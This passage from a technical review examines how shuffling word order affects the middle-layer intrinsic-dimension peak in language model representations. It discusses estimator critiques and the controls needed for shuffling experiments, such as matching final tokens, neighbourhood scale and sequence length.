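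| Viswanathan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Wikipedia | Replacing 10% to 100% of words with random ones | Prompt-level | Higher |
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-2 | Wikipedia | Random token replacement, among other damage | Tokens from a batch of passages | Higher |

The corpus-level evidence comes from a small group of connected researchers. Emily Cheng and Lei Yu coauthored both the five-model study and the one with artificial sentences. Their coauthors on the five-model study included Alessandro Laio, who helped develop the TwoNN estimator, and Diego Doimo, who helped develop GRIDE. The study by Viswanathan and colleagues shares no author with either, although one of its authors, Alberto Cazzaniga, had worked with Laio and Doimo on the protein and image transformers. The most independent corpus-level test in the table is therefore the check by Viswanathan and colleagues on 2,244 short windows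 in a single model.

The use of different texts and estimators supports these results. But the studies have overlapping authorship, and researchers who share code and habits can also share mistakes. A repetition by an outside group, with its own code and several models, would add more than another experiment by the same researchers.

The models are also getting old. The newest in the table is Llama-3-8B, released in April 2024, and the largest is Pythia-12B. No study in the table shuffled text for Gemma or Qwen, although both have the peak. Pedashenko and colleagues tested versions of both, but by replacing letters. Filling this gap would take little work or computing time. *Tracing the complexity profiles* reused the public code of the five-model study, and collecting the vectors took a few hours per model on one or two GPUs.

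The table contains no instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, and no mixture-of-experts models. In the models Kim tested before and after instruction tuning, the unevenness of the linear profile changed by at most 10%, which gives some reason to expect similar layer profiles after tuning. Wang and colleagues show a rise in a mixture-of-experts model, but they did not test whether shuffling the text flattens it.

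Nearly all the text in the table is English. Kim measured Qwen3-8B on one Chinese and five English collections, and the Chinese layer profiles correlated with the English ones at 0.94 or more, so the middle-heavy shape isn't specific to English in that model. However, shuffling moves linear and intrinsic dimension in opposite directions, so Kim's results can't be used to predict how shuffling Chinese text would affect the peak. A language that marks subjects and objects with word endings rather than word order might lose less grammatical information when shuffled. Comparing such a language with English would help separate the effects of losing word order and losing grammar.

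The protein and image transformers that Valeriani and colleagues studied would also make good tests. Shuffling a protein is much like shuffling a sentence, because it keeps the amino acids but destroys the order that determines how the protein folds. If shuffling also shrank the peak in these models, the explanation would have to cover learned sequence structure in general, not only the meaning of language.

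### Scrambled sentences and agreement between models

Other researchers have tested models on disordered text without estimating intrinsic dimension. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) measured how similarly two models represent the same sentences. They calculated the distance between every pair of sentence vectors in each model, then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A correlation of 1 means that both models rank the pairs from most to least similar in the same order. The October 2026 study covers 16 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama and Mistral.

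For 750 ordinary sentences, the average correlation in the second-to-last layer was 0.47. Wu and Khosla also gave one model an altered version of each sentence while the other model read the original. Paraphrasing the sentences lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.44, but scrambling their words lowered it to 0.22. Word order therefore affects how a model arranges sentences much more than paraphrasing does.

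Only one of the models read the scrambled text, so the fall to 0.22 doesn't show how much models disagree about it. In a separate experiment, both models read the same disrupted sentences. The correlation was 0.38 for shuffled lists of content words and 0.31 for lists of invented words, compared with about 0.48 for sentences with a single invented word. When only one model read a word list, the correlation was 0.21. The two experiments used different sentences, so the values aren't strictly comparable, but models clearly still have something in common when they process jumbled text.

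In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals almost as well as intact sentences did, and better than paraphrases did. The gap between scrambled and intact sentences then widened through the middle of the network. This fits the expectation that the point clouds for coherent and shuffled corpora are similar in the early layers.

But the method makes a small effect in the first layer almost inevitable. Wu and Khosla represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors, and an average hardly changes when the same tokens appear in a different order. Scrambling can have much effect only after attention has changed the vectors. The shuffling experiments used clouds of last-token vectors without averaging, so this result can't show at which layer the dimensions of those clouds separate.

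The correlation also covers all pairs of sentences, most of them far apart, whereas TwoNN and GRIDE estimate intrinsic dimension from near neighbours only. In a collection of 10,000 web sentences, Wu and Khosla found a correlation of about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 among each sentence's 50 nearest neighbours. Some of this drop is expected, because distances between neighbours vary less and are harder to rank. For ordinary text, Cheng and colleagues most often compared the 32nd neighbour with the 64th in clouds of 10,000 points, so their estimates depend on distances at roughly the scale where the correlation between models is weakest.

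Swapping the subject and object of a sentence reversed its meaning but hardly changed the agreement between models, which casts some doubt on the idea that their representations depend strongly on who did what to whom. Changing whether a sentence was negative, however, cut the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. The middle layers could still represent who did what, because averaging over tokens may hide that information. The large effect of a full scramble does not show that models lose this particular information.

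### Attention on shuffled and random tokens

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) used random-token text in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, a study of attention also from October 2026. They measured the average attention each token in a document receives, combining all the attention heads in all layers. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer.) They ranked the positions in each document by this average, removed the general effect of position, and compared the rankings from different models. Across 67 models and 850 natural documents, one model's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the average of the others.

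They then repeated the comparison on disrupted text, in groups of models that divide text into tokens in the same way. The Pythia group gave these correlations, using a simpler version of the measure that counts attention alone and ignores how strongly each head acts on it:

| Text | Agreement in the Pythia group |
|---|---|
| Real documents | 0.83 |
| Shuffled words | 0.72 |
| Random tokens | 0.60 |

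Agreement falls as the text loses structure, but even on random tokens it stays well above the near-zero value that Maiorca and colleagues found when they compared attention on two unrelated documents. The models' responses to random tokens are therefore not arbitrary. Some tokens probably receive a lot of attention wherever they appear, and models trained on similar text may learn to attend to the same ones.

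The exact size of the gap between shuffled words and random tokens is uncertain. The researchers limited every document to 2,048 tokens, which cover fewer characters in scrambled text than in real text. They consider the gaps below the shuffled-word value provisional, but not the drop from real text to shuffled words.

Because the study combines all the layers, it also can't show whether the drop begins early or late in the network. Attention determines which tokens contribute to a vector, but it doesn't determine how many independent directions the vectors vary in. Two models could attend to the same words and still produce vectors with different intrinsic dimensions, because they transform the information differently. The attention results would be easier to connect with the peak if researchers computed them layer by layer and estimated intrinsic dimension on the same documents.

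Mamba and RWKV models process text without attention, so Maiorca and colleagues ranked the tokens by how much a small change to each one's vector would alter the output. These rankings matched the transformers' attention about as well as rankings made the same way in a transformer did. If such different designs rely on the same words in ordinary text, they might also share the middle-layer peak, but the shuffling experiments have so far used only transformers.

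The direct evidence on the intrinsic dimension of random-token text comes from prompt-level clouds and pooled tokens, where replacing tokens with random ones raises the dimension. No experiment in the table of shuffling tests used a corpus-level cloud built from random tokens.

For such a cloud, random-token text might flatten the peak less than shuffled text does, even though it has less structure. Random-token sequences end in a much wider range of tokens than shuffled ones, and Osman and colleagues found that a richer set of final words can raise the estimated dimension. This could offset some of the loss caused by missing context.

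## Whether the estimators measure dimension at all

Nearly all of these results assume that TwoNN, GRIDE and similar estimators track the number of directions in which a set of vectors varies. Schulte and Rügamer dispute this assumption in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (AISTATS 2026). They accept the published curves but argue that the true dimension of a representation cannot rise from one layer to the next, so a rising curve must show something else.

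### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

The argument concerns Lipschitz functions, which send any two points a distance r apart to points at most Lr apart, for some fixed number L. Such a function can bend, fold, stretch or flatten a cloud of points, but it can't tear it. Linear steps, softmax, normalisation, residual additions and the usual activation functions are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them.

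Standard attention is Lipschitz only on bounded inputs, but this matters little in practice because a limited sequence length and a finite vocabulary keep them bounded. The router that assigns tokens to experts in a mixture-of-experts model is a more serious exception because its output can jump. In these models, the argument holds only within regions where the routing stays the same.

The kind of dimension at issue is pointwise dimension, which TwoNN, GRIDE and the older maximum-likelihood estimator all aim to estimate. Let μ(r) be the share of the data within distance r of a point x. The pointwise dimension at x is

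d(x) = lim (r → 0) log μ(r) / log r.

When data points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, halving the radius r of a circle leaves a quarter as many points inside it. The number of points is proportional to r², so the dimension is 2.

The theorem is that if a Lipschitz function f maps one cloud to another, then d(f(x)) ≤ d(x) for almost every point x. The function sends all the data within a small distance ρ of x to within Lρ of f(x), where L is its Lipschitz constant. The ball of radius Lρ around f(x) therefore holds at least as large a share of the data as the ball of radius ρ around x. If the share around x shrinks like ρ^{d(x)}, the share around f(x) cannot shrink faster, so d(f(x)) cannot exceed d(x). The constant L does not affect the dimension because log L stays fixed while log ρ goes to minus infinity.

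By the theorem, the true dimension can stay level or fall from one layer to the next, but never rise. The rising half of every reported profile therefore can't be true dimension. Treating the estimates as lower bounds, as researchers often do, doesn't explain the rise, because an estimator that consistently understated the dimension would still never show one. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true values.

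They also considered whether the data lie on several separate surfaces, such as one for each kind of image, in which case the theorem applies to each surface. When they estimated the dimension for single categories of photographs in ResNet-34, an image network, the curves still rose.

### Estimates for language models and for known shapes

Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 WikiText prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They took the last-token vector at each layer and applied GRIDE at six scales, from the first and second neighbours to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models and fell later. A group other than Cheng and colleagues has therefore reproduced the rise and fall on ordinary text, although with the same software package, DADApy. Schulte and Rügamer did not test shuffled text.

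They also tested TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator on data of known dimension, spreading 5,000 points evenly through a ball and repeating this 20 times for each dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours in the maximum-likelihood estimator did not remove the error. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in spaces with more or fewer dimensions hardly changed the estimates, so the error does not come from the number of coordinates in each vector.

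This bias would not by itself produce the flattening. If an estimator understates high dimensions more than low ones, it narrows the gap between two clouds but keeps them in the right order, as long as its estimates still increase with the true dimension. But real clouds are much less regular than an evenly filled ball. In *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Tempczyk and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on simple shapes does not carry over to other kinds of data, and that leading methods fail under targeted stress tests.

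### What makes the curves rise

Schulte and Rügamer then examined the distances used in the estimates. As text passes through the layers, the last-token vectors of different prompts move apart. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards 1. If every point's two nearest neighbours lay at distances 1.0 and 1.1, TwoNN would estimate a dimension of about 10. Adding 1.0 to both distances would raise the estimate to about 20. In later layers, the farther neighbours move away slightly faster than the nearer ones, and the estimate falls.

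Vector length can't explain the middle-layer peak because it is the same in every layer of these models. The angles between vectors don't fit either, because they change little before the last layer. Until then, the average cosine similarity stays around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia.

The vectors' distance from the origin grows through the layers, much as the distances between neighbours do, and Schulte and Rügamer suggest that this expansion produces the intrinsic-dimension curves. It can't be the whole explanation, because estimates based on ratios of distances change only if the expansion is uneven.

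To look for unevenness, they measured the entropy

S = −Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the share of the cloud's variance along the i-th principal component. Entropy is high when the variance is spread over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. Its curve closely resembled that of the estimated dimension in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. They propose that the published profiles really show how variance is spread across straight directions, and how this changes with depth.

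When Lee and colleagues shuffled their artificial sentences, the intrinsic dimension fell but the linear dimension rose. This seems at first to contradict the proposal, because the two should have moved together if both reflected the spread of variance.

But entropy and the 99% count can rank two clouds in opposite orders. A cloud with half its variance along each of two directions needs two components to reach 99%, and its entropy is 0.69. A cloud with 97% of its variance along one direction and 0.1% along each of 30 more needs 21 components, but its entropy is 0.24. Shuffling could therefore raise the linear dimension by adding many low-variance directions while it lowers the entropy. Computing the entropy of clouds from coherent and shuffled text would show whether the proposal extends to the flattening.

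A small group of unusual points can also push the distance ratios towards 1. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, studied the table of vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. Some of these vectors are very short, so they are the nearest neighbours of thousands of longer ones, all at almost the same distance. In Pythia, a maximum-likelihood estimate for the table rose from 27 in the model with 160 million parameters to 122 in the one with 12 billion. After Quemy removed the shortest 10% of the vectors, the estimate was between about 10 and 17 at every size.

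Quemy studies only the input table and leaves later layers to future work, but the result shows that a minority of points can create an apparent trend in dimension with model size. If the middle-layer point clouds for coherent and shuffled text contained different numbers of such points, their dimension estimates could differ for the same reason.

### Last tokens and finite text

The theorem applies only if each cloud is a function of the one before it. This is true in a convolutional network if researchers use each layer's whole output, as Ansuini and colleagues did, but not for last-token vectors, which also depend, through attention, on the vectors at earlier positions.

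In a sequence of two positions, each holding one number that varies freely, the last token's vector depends only on its own number before attention, so its cloud has one dimension. Once attention adds the other number along a new direction, the cloud has two. The true dimension of the last-token cloud has therefore risen, but the theorem still holds for the whole sequence, which had two dimensions throughout.

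Schulte and Rügamer explain that the last position draws on all earlier ones, but they do not work out the theorem for the last-token cloud alone. For that cloud, the theorem gives only an upper limit, the dimension of the whole input. With 20 tokens, this limit could easily be high enough to allow a peak. The same limitation applies to prompt-level clouds and the averaged vectors that Valeriani and colleagues used.

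A separate argument, based on text being finite, shows that the pointwise dimension is zero at every layer, whichever token researchers choose. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many prompts, so a layer can produce only countably many vectors. Each vector that occurs has some probability c greater than zero, and a ball of any radius r around it contains at least that much of the data. As r shrinks, log r goes to minus infinity while log c stays fixed, so the pointwise dimension is zero.

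By this standard, the true dimension of a language model's representations is zero at every layer, whether the input is novels, shuffled novels or random tokens, so it can't distinguish any of the things the experiments compare. Lee and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the points as if they came from a continuous surface, but Schulte and Rügamer doubt that this idealisation suits text, because nothing lies between two words the way intermediate shades lie between two colours.

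Both arguments concern what happens as distances shrink to zero, but an estimator uses the finite distances between sampled points. If 10,000 points are scattered over a ribbon 100 metres long and 1 millimetre wide, neighbouring points are typically several millimetres apart, so the width hardly matters and TwoNN gives an estimate close to 1. If a linear step then stretches the width to 100 metres, the estimate rises to about 2. The ribbon's true dimension is two throughout, but the rise still reflects a real change, because the width now affects the distances between neighbours.

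The theorem does not apply to a comparison at a single layer, because it limits how one point cloud changes from layer to layer, not how two datasets differ. Coherent and shuffled text pass through the same weights, so if the number of points and the estimator's settings also match, a difference in the estimates must come from how the two sets of points are arranged. That difference is still evidence of how the model responds to word order, even if it is not a difference in true dimension.

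### The choice of neighbourhood scale

Cheng and colleagues used the same number of points for coherent and shuffled text, but not always the same k. They chose k by looking for a plateau separately in each combination of model, corpus and text condition, and the two values matched in only three of the fifteen coherent-shuffled pairs. The table gives k for coherent text, then for shuffled text.

| Model | BookCorpus | The Pile | WikiText |
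|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32, 128 | 64, 128 | 64, 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 64, 128 | 128, 256 | 64, 32 |
| OLMo-7B | 32, 8 | 32, 128 | 32, 16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 16, 16 | 32, 16 | 16, 16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32, 32 | 32, 64 | 32, 16 |

Choosing k separately for each cloud makes sense because two clouds can differ in noise and curvature, so the most reliable scale for one may be a poor choice for the other. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) also does this, selecting a plateau for each model and checkpoint. But if the plateau is not flat, two clouds with the same geometry can give different estimates at different k.

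Noise tends to raise the estimate at small k, as it did for Denti and colleagues' noisy spiral, but the effect can be much smaller. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) added noise to shapes of known dimension, in proportion to the distances between neighbours. At one of the higher noise levels, GRIDE's estimates were 8.7% too high on average, compared with 12.0% for a method that relies on closer neighbours.

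Repeated final words can have the opposite effect. Osman and colleagues found that the estimate rises once the scale is large enough that a point's neighbours end in other words. For Llama on BookCorpus, GRIDE compares the 32nd and 64th neighbours in coherent text but the 128th and 256th in shuffled text. If a word ends 100 of the 10,000 sequences, both neighbours can end in that word in the coherent cloud, but neither can in the shuffled cloud. This would raise the shuffled estimate and make the flattening look smaller. On WikiText, where Llama's k is smaller for shuffled text, the same effect would make the flattening look larger.

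We therefore can't tell from k alone which way a given comparison is biased. In the table, k is larger for shuffled text in six pairs and smaller in six, so a bias that always raised or always lowered the estimate at larger k would exaggerate the flattening in half the pairs and hide it in the other half. Cheng and colleagues report low values for shuffled text throughout, which is some reassurance that such a bias doesn't explain the flattening.

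Their test of halving and doubling k does not fully cover this comparison. They describe it for the curves in the main text and do not say whether it included shuffled text. In four of the fifteen pairs, the two values of k also differ by a factor of four, which is more than a single halving or doubling.

Osman and colleagues tested coherent text over a wider range, using six scales. In the notation of Cheng and colleagues, these scales run from k = 8 to k = 256, the same range as in the table. The middle-layer peak was relatively stable across all six, whether the neighbours ended in the same word or in different ones, so the peak for coherent text does not depend on a particular choice of k.

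A second, sharper peak appeared near the end of the network only when the scale matched the number of passages per word. Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact that arises because the comparison begins to include neighbours with other final words in the later layers. Some of the late peaks in other studies might have the same cause.

The scale k also varies across training checkpoints. For the Pile and WikiText, Cheng and colleagues used k = 4 at Pythia's step 512 but 32 or 64 at the later checkpoints they list, so part of the change between steps 512 and 4,000 could come from the estimator. For BookCorpus they used 32 at every listed checkpoint, which makes it the fairest of the three for judging how the peak grows.

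Lee and colleagues' experiment with artificial sentences helps here because it used TwoNN, which has no neighbourhood size k to choose, and shuffling still lowered the estimate in all nine models. But *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) points out that TwoNN is more vulnerable to noise than GRIDE is at larger scales. The same neighbour rank can also correspond to different distances in the point clouds for intact and shuffled text.

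Final words also complicate the comparison between coherent and shuffled sentences. Only 50 words can end a coherent sentence, so each ends about 200 of the 10,000. After shuffling, any of a sentence's 17 words can come last, and most final words end only about 12 sentences each. Osman and colleagues found that more examples of each word raise the estimate, as long as neighbours share a final word. That would raise the estimate for coherent sentences relative to shuffled ones, although they did not test neighbours as close as those TwoNN uses.

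The change in final words probably doesn't explain the whole collapse. Five-word sentences have a similar imbalance, with about 200 examples of each final word before shuffling and about 40 of most final words after it, yet the gap there is close to zero. In the natural corpora, the final words match almost exactly, so a change in them can't explain the result on natural text. A varying k can't explain the result on artificial sentences, so no single fault accounts for both results.

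### Reading the estimate as a pattern of distances

The estimates still have a clear meaning as summaries of neighbour distances. If the estimate is 40, the radius of a ball around a typical point has to grow by about 1.7% for the ball to contain twice as many neighbours, compared with about 3.5% if the estimate is 20.

In these terms, the flattening means that a coherent sequence's neighbours in the middle layers lie at more nearly equal distances than a shuffled sequence's. Inside a single long prompt, shuffling does the opposite, making the distances more nearly equal. Both statements describe how the network's behaviour changes with word order, and neither requires the vectors to lie on a smooth surface. Schulte and Rügamer themselves regard the layer profiles as evidence of a real geometric pattern, because independently trained models share it.

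Interpreting the estimates as counts of features is much harder to defend. An estimate of 40 doesn't show that a layer represents 40 separate properties of a text, and a fall to 20 doesn't show that it has lost half of them. This weakens the explanation from predictive learning, in which the number of features a model extracts determines the intrinsic dimension of its representations. The ordering of the artificial datasets is easier to defend, because it only requires estimates to be higher for sentences with more free choices, not to count those choices correctly.

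## Controls that a shuffling experiment needs

Shuffled text is both unfamiliar to the model and largely meaningless, and either property might flatten the peak. The middle layers may have less to represent when the text has little meaning, or the model may respond to all unfamiliar text with similar internal states.

To separate the explanations, researchers need text that is unfamiliar but meaningful, or familiar but meaningless. They also need to control for side effects of shuffling, such as a change in the final token.

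### Strange text and meaningless text

The table compares coherent and shuffled text with some alternatives, using made-up examples.

| Text | Example | Grammar | Sentence meaning | Familiar to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | The old dog slept by the warm fire | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fluent but improbable | The old judge knitted by the warm crater | Yes | Yes | Less so |
| Real words swapped within parts of speech | The loud spoon voted by the square rumour | Yes | No | Less so |
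| Invented words | The plim drobe snarved by the frint glope | Yes | No | No |
| Shuffled | fire the by old slept the dog warm | No | Mostly lost | No |
| Shuffled, in a model trained on shuffled text | fire the by old slept the dog warm | No | Mostly lost | Yes |

Linguists call sentences with invented words "jabberwocky", after Lewis Carroll's poem. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes how to make them from English sentences with known grammatical structure, using plausible one-syllable words from a database of about 359,000 invented ones.

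Language models can still pick up some grammar from jabberwocky, sentences whose words are invented. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared grammars built on nested phrases, as in natural languages, with artificial ones based on word position. The gap in models' performance between the two was smaller with invented words than with English ones, but it was consistently present. The study treats jabberwocky as outside the models' training distribution, so a low dimension on such text could still come from unfamiliarity. A high dimension would be more informative, because it would show that strange input doesn't always flatten the peak.

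Wu and Khosla included jabberwocky, which keeps sentence structure but uses invented words, in their study of agreement between models. The correlation was 0.34 for jabberwocky, 0.38 for shuffled lists of real words and 0.31 for shuffled lists of invented words. Agreement was slightly lower without familiar words than without sentence structure. That fits the unfamiliarity explanation, but invented words also lack meaning, so the loss of meaning could explain it too. Estimating the intrinsic dimension of the same sentences would be a useful first test, although 750 sentences per condition is a small sample for that estimate.

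Invented words are rarely in a model's vocabulary, so the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits them into several pieces, which makes the sequence longer. Replacing words with other real words largely avoids this. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026) did so in a study of brain scans, *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*. They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers in descriptions of images with other words from the same collection, matching the part of speech where possible. This kept the number of words, the function words and the position of every content word the same.

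Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, combined this kind of swap with shuffling, using four versions of a collection of simple stories: intact, shuffled, swapped, and both shuffled and swapped. Parra trained three small GPT-2 models on each version, then measured how well the models' vectors predicted people's brain responses. Neither change alone detectably lowered the scores, though the models trained on the stories with both changes scored lowest.

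Applied to the input of an already trained model, the same design could separate grammar from meaning. Let D be the height of the peak in each version. The quantity to calculate is

(D_intact − D_shuffled) − (D_swapped − D_both).

If the peak depends on grammar alone, shuffling should lower it equally whether or not the words make sense together. With made-up heights of 40 for the intact and swapped versions and 20 for the two shuffled ones, shuffling lowers the peak by 20 in both cases, so the difference between the drops is 0. If the peak depends on sentence meaning, the swapped version already has a low peak, and shuffling can lower it only a little further. With heights of 40 for the intact version and 20 for the other three, the drops are 20 and 0, so the difference is 20.

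Unfamiliarity could also produce a result of 20, because swapped text is strange too. Fluent but improbable text can separate the two explanations if it is as hard for the model to predict as the swapped text. Researchers would calculate the average surprisal of each passage and keep only pairs of improbable and swapped passages with similar values. Matching improbable text to shuffled text would be harder, because few fluent passages are likely to have such high surprisal.

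Differences in grammar and genre could confound this comparison. In all three grammatical contrasts in *Tracing the complexity profiles*, the more complex sentences had higher surprisal. If the improbable passages also had more complex grammar, the grammar alone might raise their intrinsic dimension. Genre also affects intrinsic dimension, at least when it is measured within single texts. Pedashenko and colleagues found values of about 8 for scientific prose, 9 for encyclopedia articles and 10.5 for fiction and opinion. The low BookCorpus peaks that Cheng and colleagues attribute partly to unfamiliarity might therefore reflect genre instead.

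A more direct test is to measure the peak on shuffled text in a model trained on such text. The model should show a full peak if unfamiliarity causes the flattening, but the peak should stay low if it requires grammar or meaning. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) examines several models of this kind, including versions of RoBERTa (a model that learns by filling in missing words) trained on shuffled sentences and one trained on a fully reshuffled corpus.

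Coherent text is less useful in this test because, for a model trained on random orders, it is one more possible order. RoBERTa also reads in both directions, so every token has access to the whole sequence, not only the last. Left-to-right models, like those Parra trained, would be easier to compare with the existing results.

### The last token of a 17-word sentence

After shuffling, most of the artificial sentences no longer end in a job name, and in 4 of 17 cases the final word is "the" or "then". The table gives the expected numbers for a cloud of 10,000 sentences.

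| Final word | Coherent | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| A job from the last slot | 10,000 (200 for each job) | 588 (about 12 for each job) |
| A word from one of the other 12 variable slots | 0 | 7,059 (about 12 for each word in each slot) |
| "The" or "the" | 0 | 1,765 |
| "then" | 0 | 588 |

Besides leaving fewer examples of most final words, shuffling creates large groups ending in "the" and "then", which add another possible error. If each point's nearest neighbours share its final word, TwoNN averages the reciprocals of the groups' dimensions. For groups that contain shares w_g of the points and have dimensions d_g, the estimate d follows from

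1/d = Σ w_g / d_g.

A low-dimensional group of sentences affects the overall estimate much more than a high-dimensional group of the same size. If the 24% of sentences ending in "the" or "then" had a dimension of 5 and all the others had a dimension of 30, the overall estimate would be about 14. If those 24% had a dimension of 100 instead, the estimate would be about 36. A model that represented nearly all shuffled sentences ending in "the" alike could therefore halve the estimate without any change in the other representations.

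These numbers hold only if the models' input had no final full stop. Lee and colleagues print one in their template but don't say whether they included it in the input or how they treated it when shuffling. If it stayed at the end of every sentence, all the clouds would have the same final token and the problem would disappear. If they shuffled it as an eighteenth item, all the coherent sentences would end in a full stop but only about 556 of the 10,000 shuffled ones would. Their published code should show what they did.

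The final token can also differ from the final word. Of the 50 jobs in the last slot, 17 end in "-ologist", including "ichthyologist" and "anesthesiologist". If the tokenizer splits the rarer names, several of them may end in the same token, leaving fewer than 50 distinct final tokens.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, kept the last token the same in ordered and shuffled text. They took 1,000 passages of 15 tokens and 1,000 of 500 to 600 tokens from WikiText, all ending in a full stop, and shuffled only the words before the full stop. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the ordered passages still tended to have a higher intrinsic dimension than the shuffled ones. They found the same tendency in vectors taken four tokens from the end, where the token varies.

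A change in the final token therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But Haim and McNamee measured the participation ratio, a linear measure, so their result needs repeating with TwoNN or GRIDE.

Their result is also useful for two questions left open by earlier experiments:

- Shuffling lowered the participation ratio, whereas it raised the number of components needed for 99% of the variance in the artificial sentences. The two results are compatible if shuffling adds many minor directions while concentrating most of the variance in a few. Schulte and Rügamer's proposal about the spread of variance would also predict a fall in the participation ratio if it extends to shuffled text.
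- The tendency held for passages of 500 to 600 tokens. This suggests that the opposite effect inside a single prompt comes from the kind of cloud, not from the length of the text.

### What each shuffle preserves

Shuffling within sequences avoids the loss of topic that comes with corpus-wide shuffling, but there are several ways to reorder a sentence. *Mission* (2024), a study of artificial languages made by altering English, describes three:

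- A random shuffle gives every sentence its own new order, which nobody can reverse from the result.
- A fixed shuffle reorders all sentences of the same length in the same way.
- A local shuffle reorders tokens only within short windows, so the broad order of the sentence survives.

A fixed shuffle would suit the 17-word grammar well. Researchers could choose an order that leaves the seventeenth word in place, so that each sentence and its shuffled version end with the same word. Anyone who knew the new order could also restore the original sentence, so no information would be lost. If the dimension still fell, it would have to be because the model can't use the information in that form.

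Local shuffles could show whether order within phrases matters more than order over longer spans. They disrupt phrases but keep a sentence's overall order, whereas the block shuffling that Viswanathan and colleagues used on long prompts keeps phrases but disrupts the overall order. If shuffling within windows of three or four tokens flattened the corpus-level peak almost completely, the order within phrases would be the main factor. A weak shuffle can make the effect look smaller than it is, so studies should report how far words moved.

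### Token counts and the start of the sequence

Shuffling tokens removes more structure than shuffling words because it also scatters the pieces of rare words, which would exaggerate the effect of word order. Shuffling whole words keeps the pieces together, but the tokenizer then has to process the new text and may divide it differently. Many tokenizers treat the space before a word as part of its token, so a word can receive a different token when it moves to the beginning of the text. BookCorpus is all in lower case, which can also change how a tokenizer splits names.

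Nadolskis and colleagues checked for such side effects by splitting their texts into words and rebuilding them in the original order, and this did not change their results. In a shuffling experiment, the coherent text should go through the same steps as the shuffled text, except for the reordering.

Sequences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. Long technical words cluster in certain passages of real text, but corpus-wide shuffling spreads them evenly, so coherent 20-word sequences probably vary more in token count than shuffled ones. This extra variation could raise the intrinsic dimension of coherent text and exaggerate the flattening, especially in OPT, because of its position vectors. An experiment can avoid this problem by using sequences that all have the same number of tokens in the model being tested.

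Differences in text length can reverse a result. Nadolskis and colleagues compared how much image features improved predictions of brain activity when added to short captions and to long descriptions. In brain areas that respond to places, the difference between the two improvements was +0.012 in one participant and +0.015 in the other. When they combined four captions to match the length of a description, the differences became −0.031 and −0.023.

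Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, studied how far a model's vector moves when a prompt includes worked examples. The examples made the prompts five to eight times longer, so Ovcharov used random text of the same length to measure the effect of length separately. The random text moved the vector 79% as far as the examples did in Llama 3.3 70B, but only 11% as far in Qwen3 32B.

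Coherent and shuffled sequences usually have similar lengths, so controlling for length is most useful for finding out why the gap in intrinsic dimension between them is larger in longer sentences. Putting 12 random words before both the coherent and shuffled versions of each five-word artificial sentence would add length without adding grammar or sense. If the gap stayed near zero, length alone would not be enough to produce it. Ovcharov points out that random text also differs from real text in its word frequencies and predictability, so this control doesn't isolate length perfectly.

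The experiment also needs to control what occupies the first position in the sequence, because many models attend heavily to that position whatever it contains. Only some models' tokenizers add a start-of-sequence token by default. Without one, the first position holds an ordinary word. In the artificial grammar, that word is always "The" in coherent sentences but can be any of the 17 words in shuffled ones. This difference would probably add variation to the point cloud for shuffled text and hide some of the flattening. Using the same start token in every condition makes the first position identical, although the first real word still varies.

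### Duplicate points and random tokens

In the first layer, each vector is still close to the model's stored vector for its token. *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes that repeated tokens there produce points that coincide exactly. Before any attention step, the 10,000 coherent 17-word sentences can occupy at most 50 locations, one for each final job name. Most points are then at distance zero from both nearest neighbours, so TwoNN's ratio is undefined. Ending every sentence with a full stop solves the last-token problem but puts all 10,000 points at the same location.

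Whole sentences can also repeat. If each sentence has only three free choices, each from a list of 50, there are 125,000 possible sentences, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 400 identical pairs. Shuffling gives the two sentences in nearly every pair different word orders, so the shuffled set has far fewer duplicates than the original.

Duplicates can bias the estimate in either direction. If a point has one duplicate, its r₁ is 0 and its ratio r₂/r₁ is infinite, which lowers the estimate. Any other point whose nearest neighbour is one of the pair is equally far from both, so its ratio is 1, which raises the estimate. The net effect depends on how the software treats infinite ratios. Researchers should remove duplicate sentences before estimating the dimension and start the layer profile after the first attention step.

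Estimates for the input layer can be unreliable. Mabrok found inflated maximum-likelihood estimates there but well-behaved ones from the next layer onwards. Random-token text is especially vulnerable because, before the first attention step, its corpus-level cloud is a sample of the model's table of stored vectors. Quemy found unusually short vectors in that table, which could inflate the estimate. An inflated estimate at the input layer would make any later peak look smaller.

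### How many points and how many shuffles

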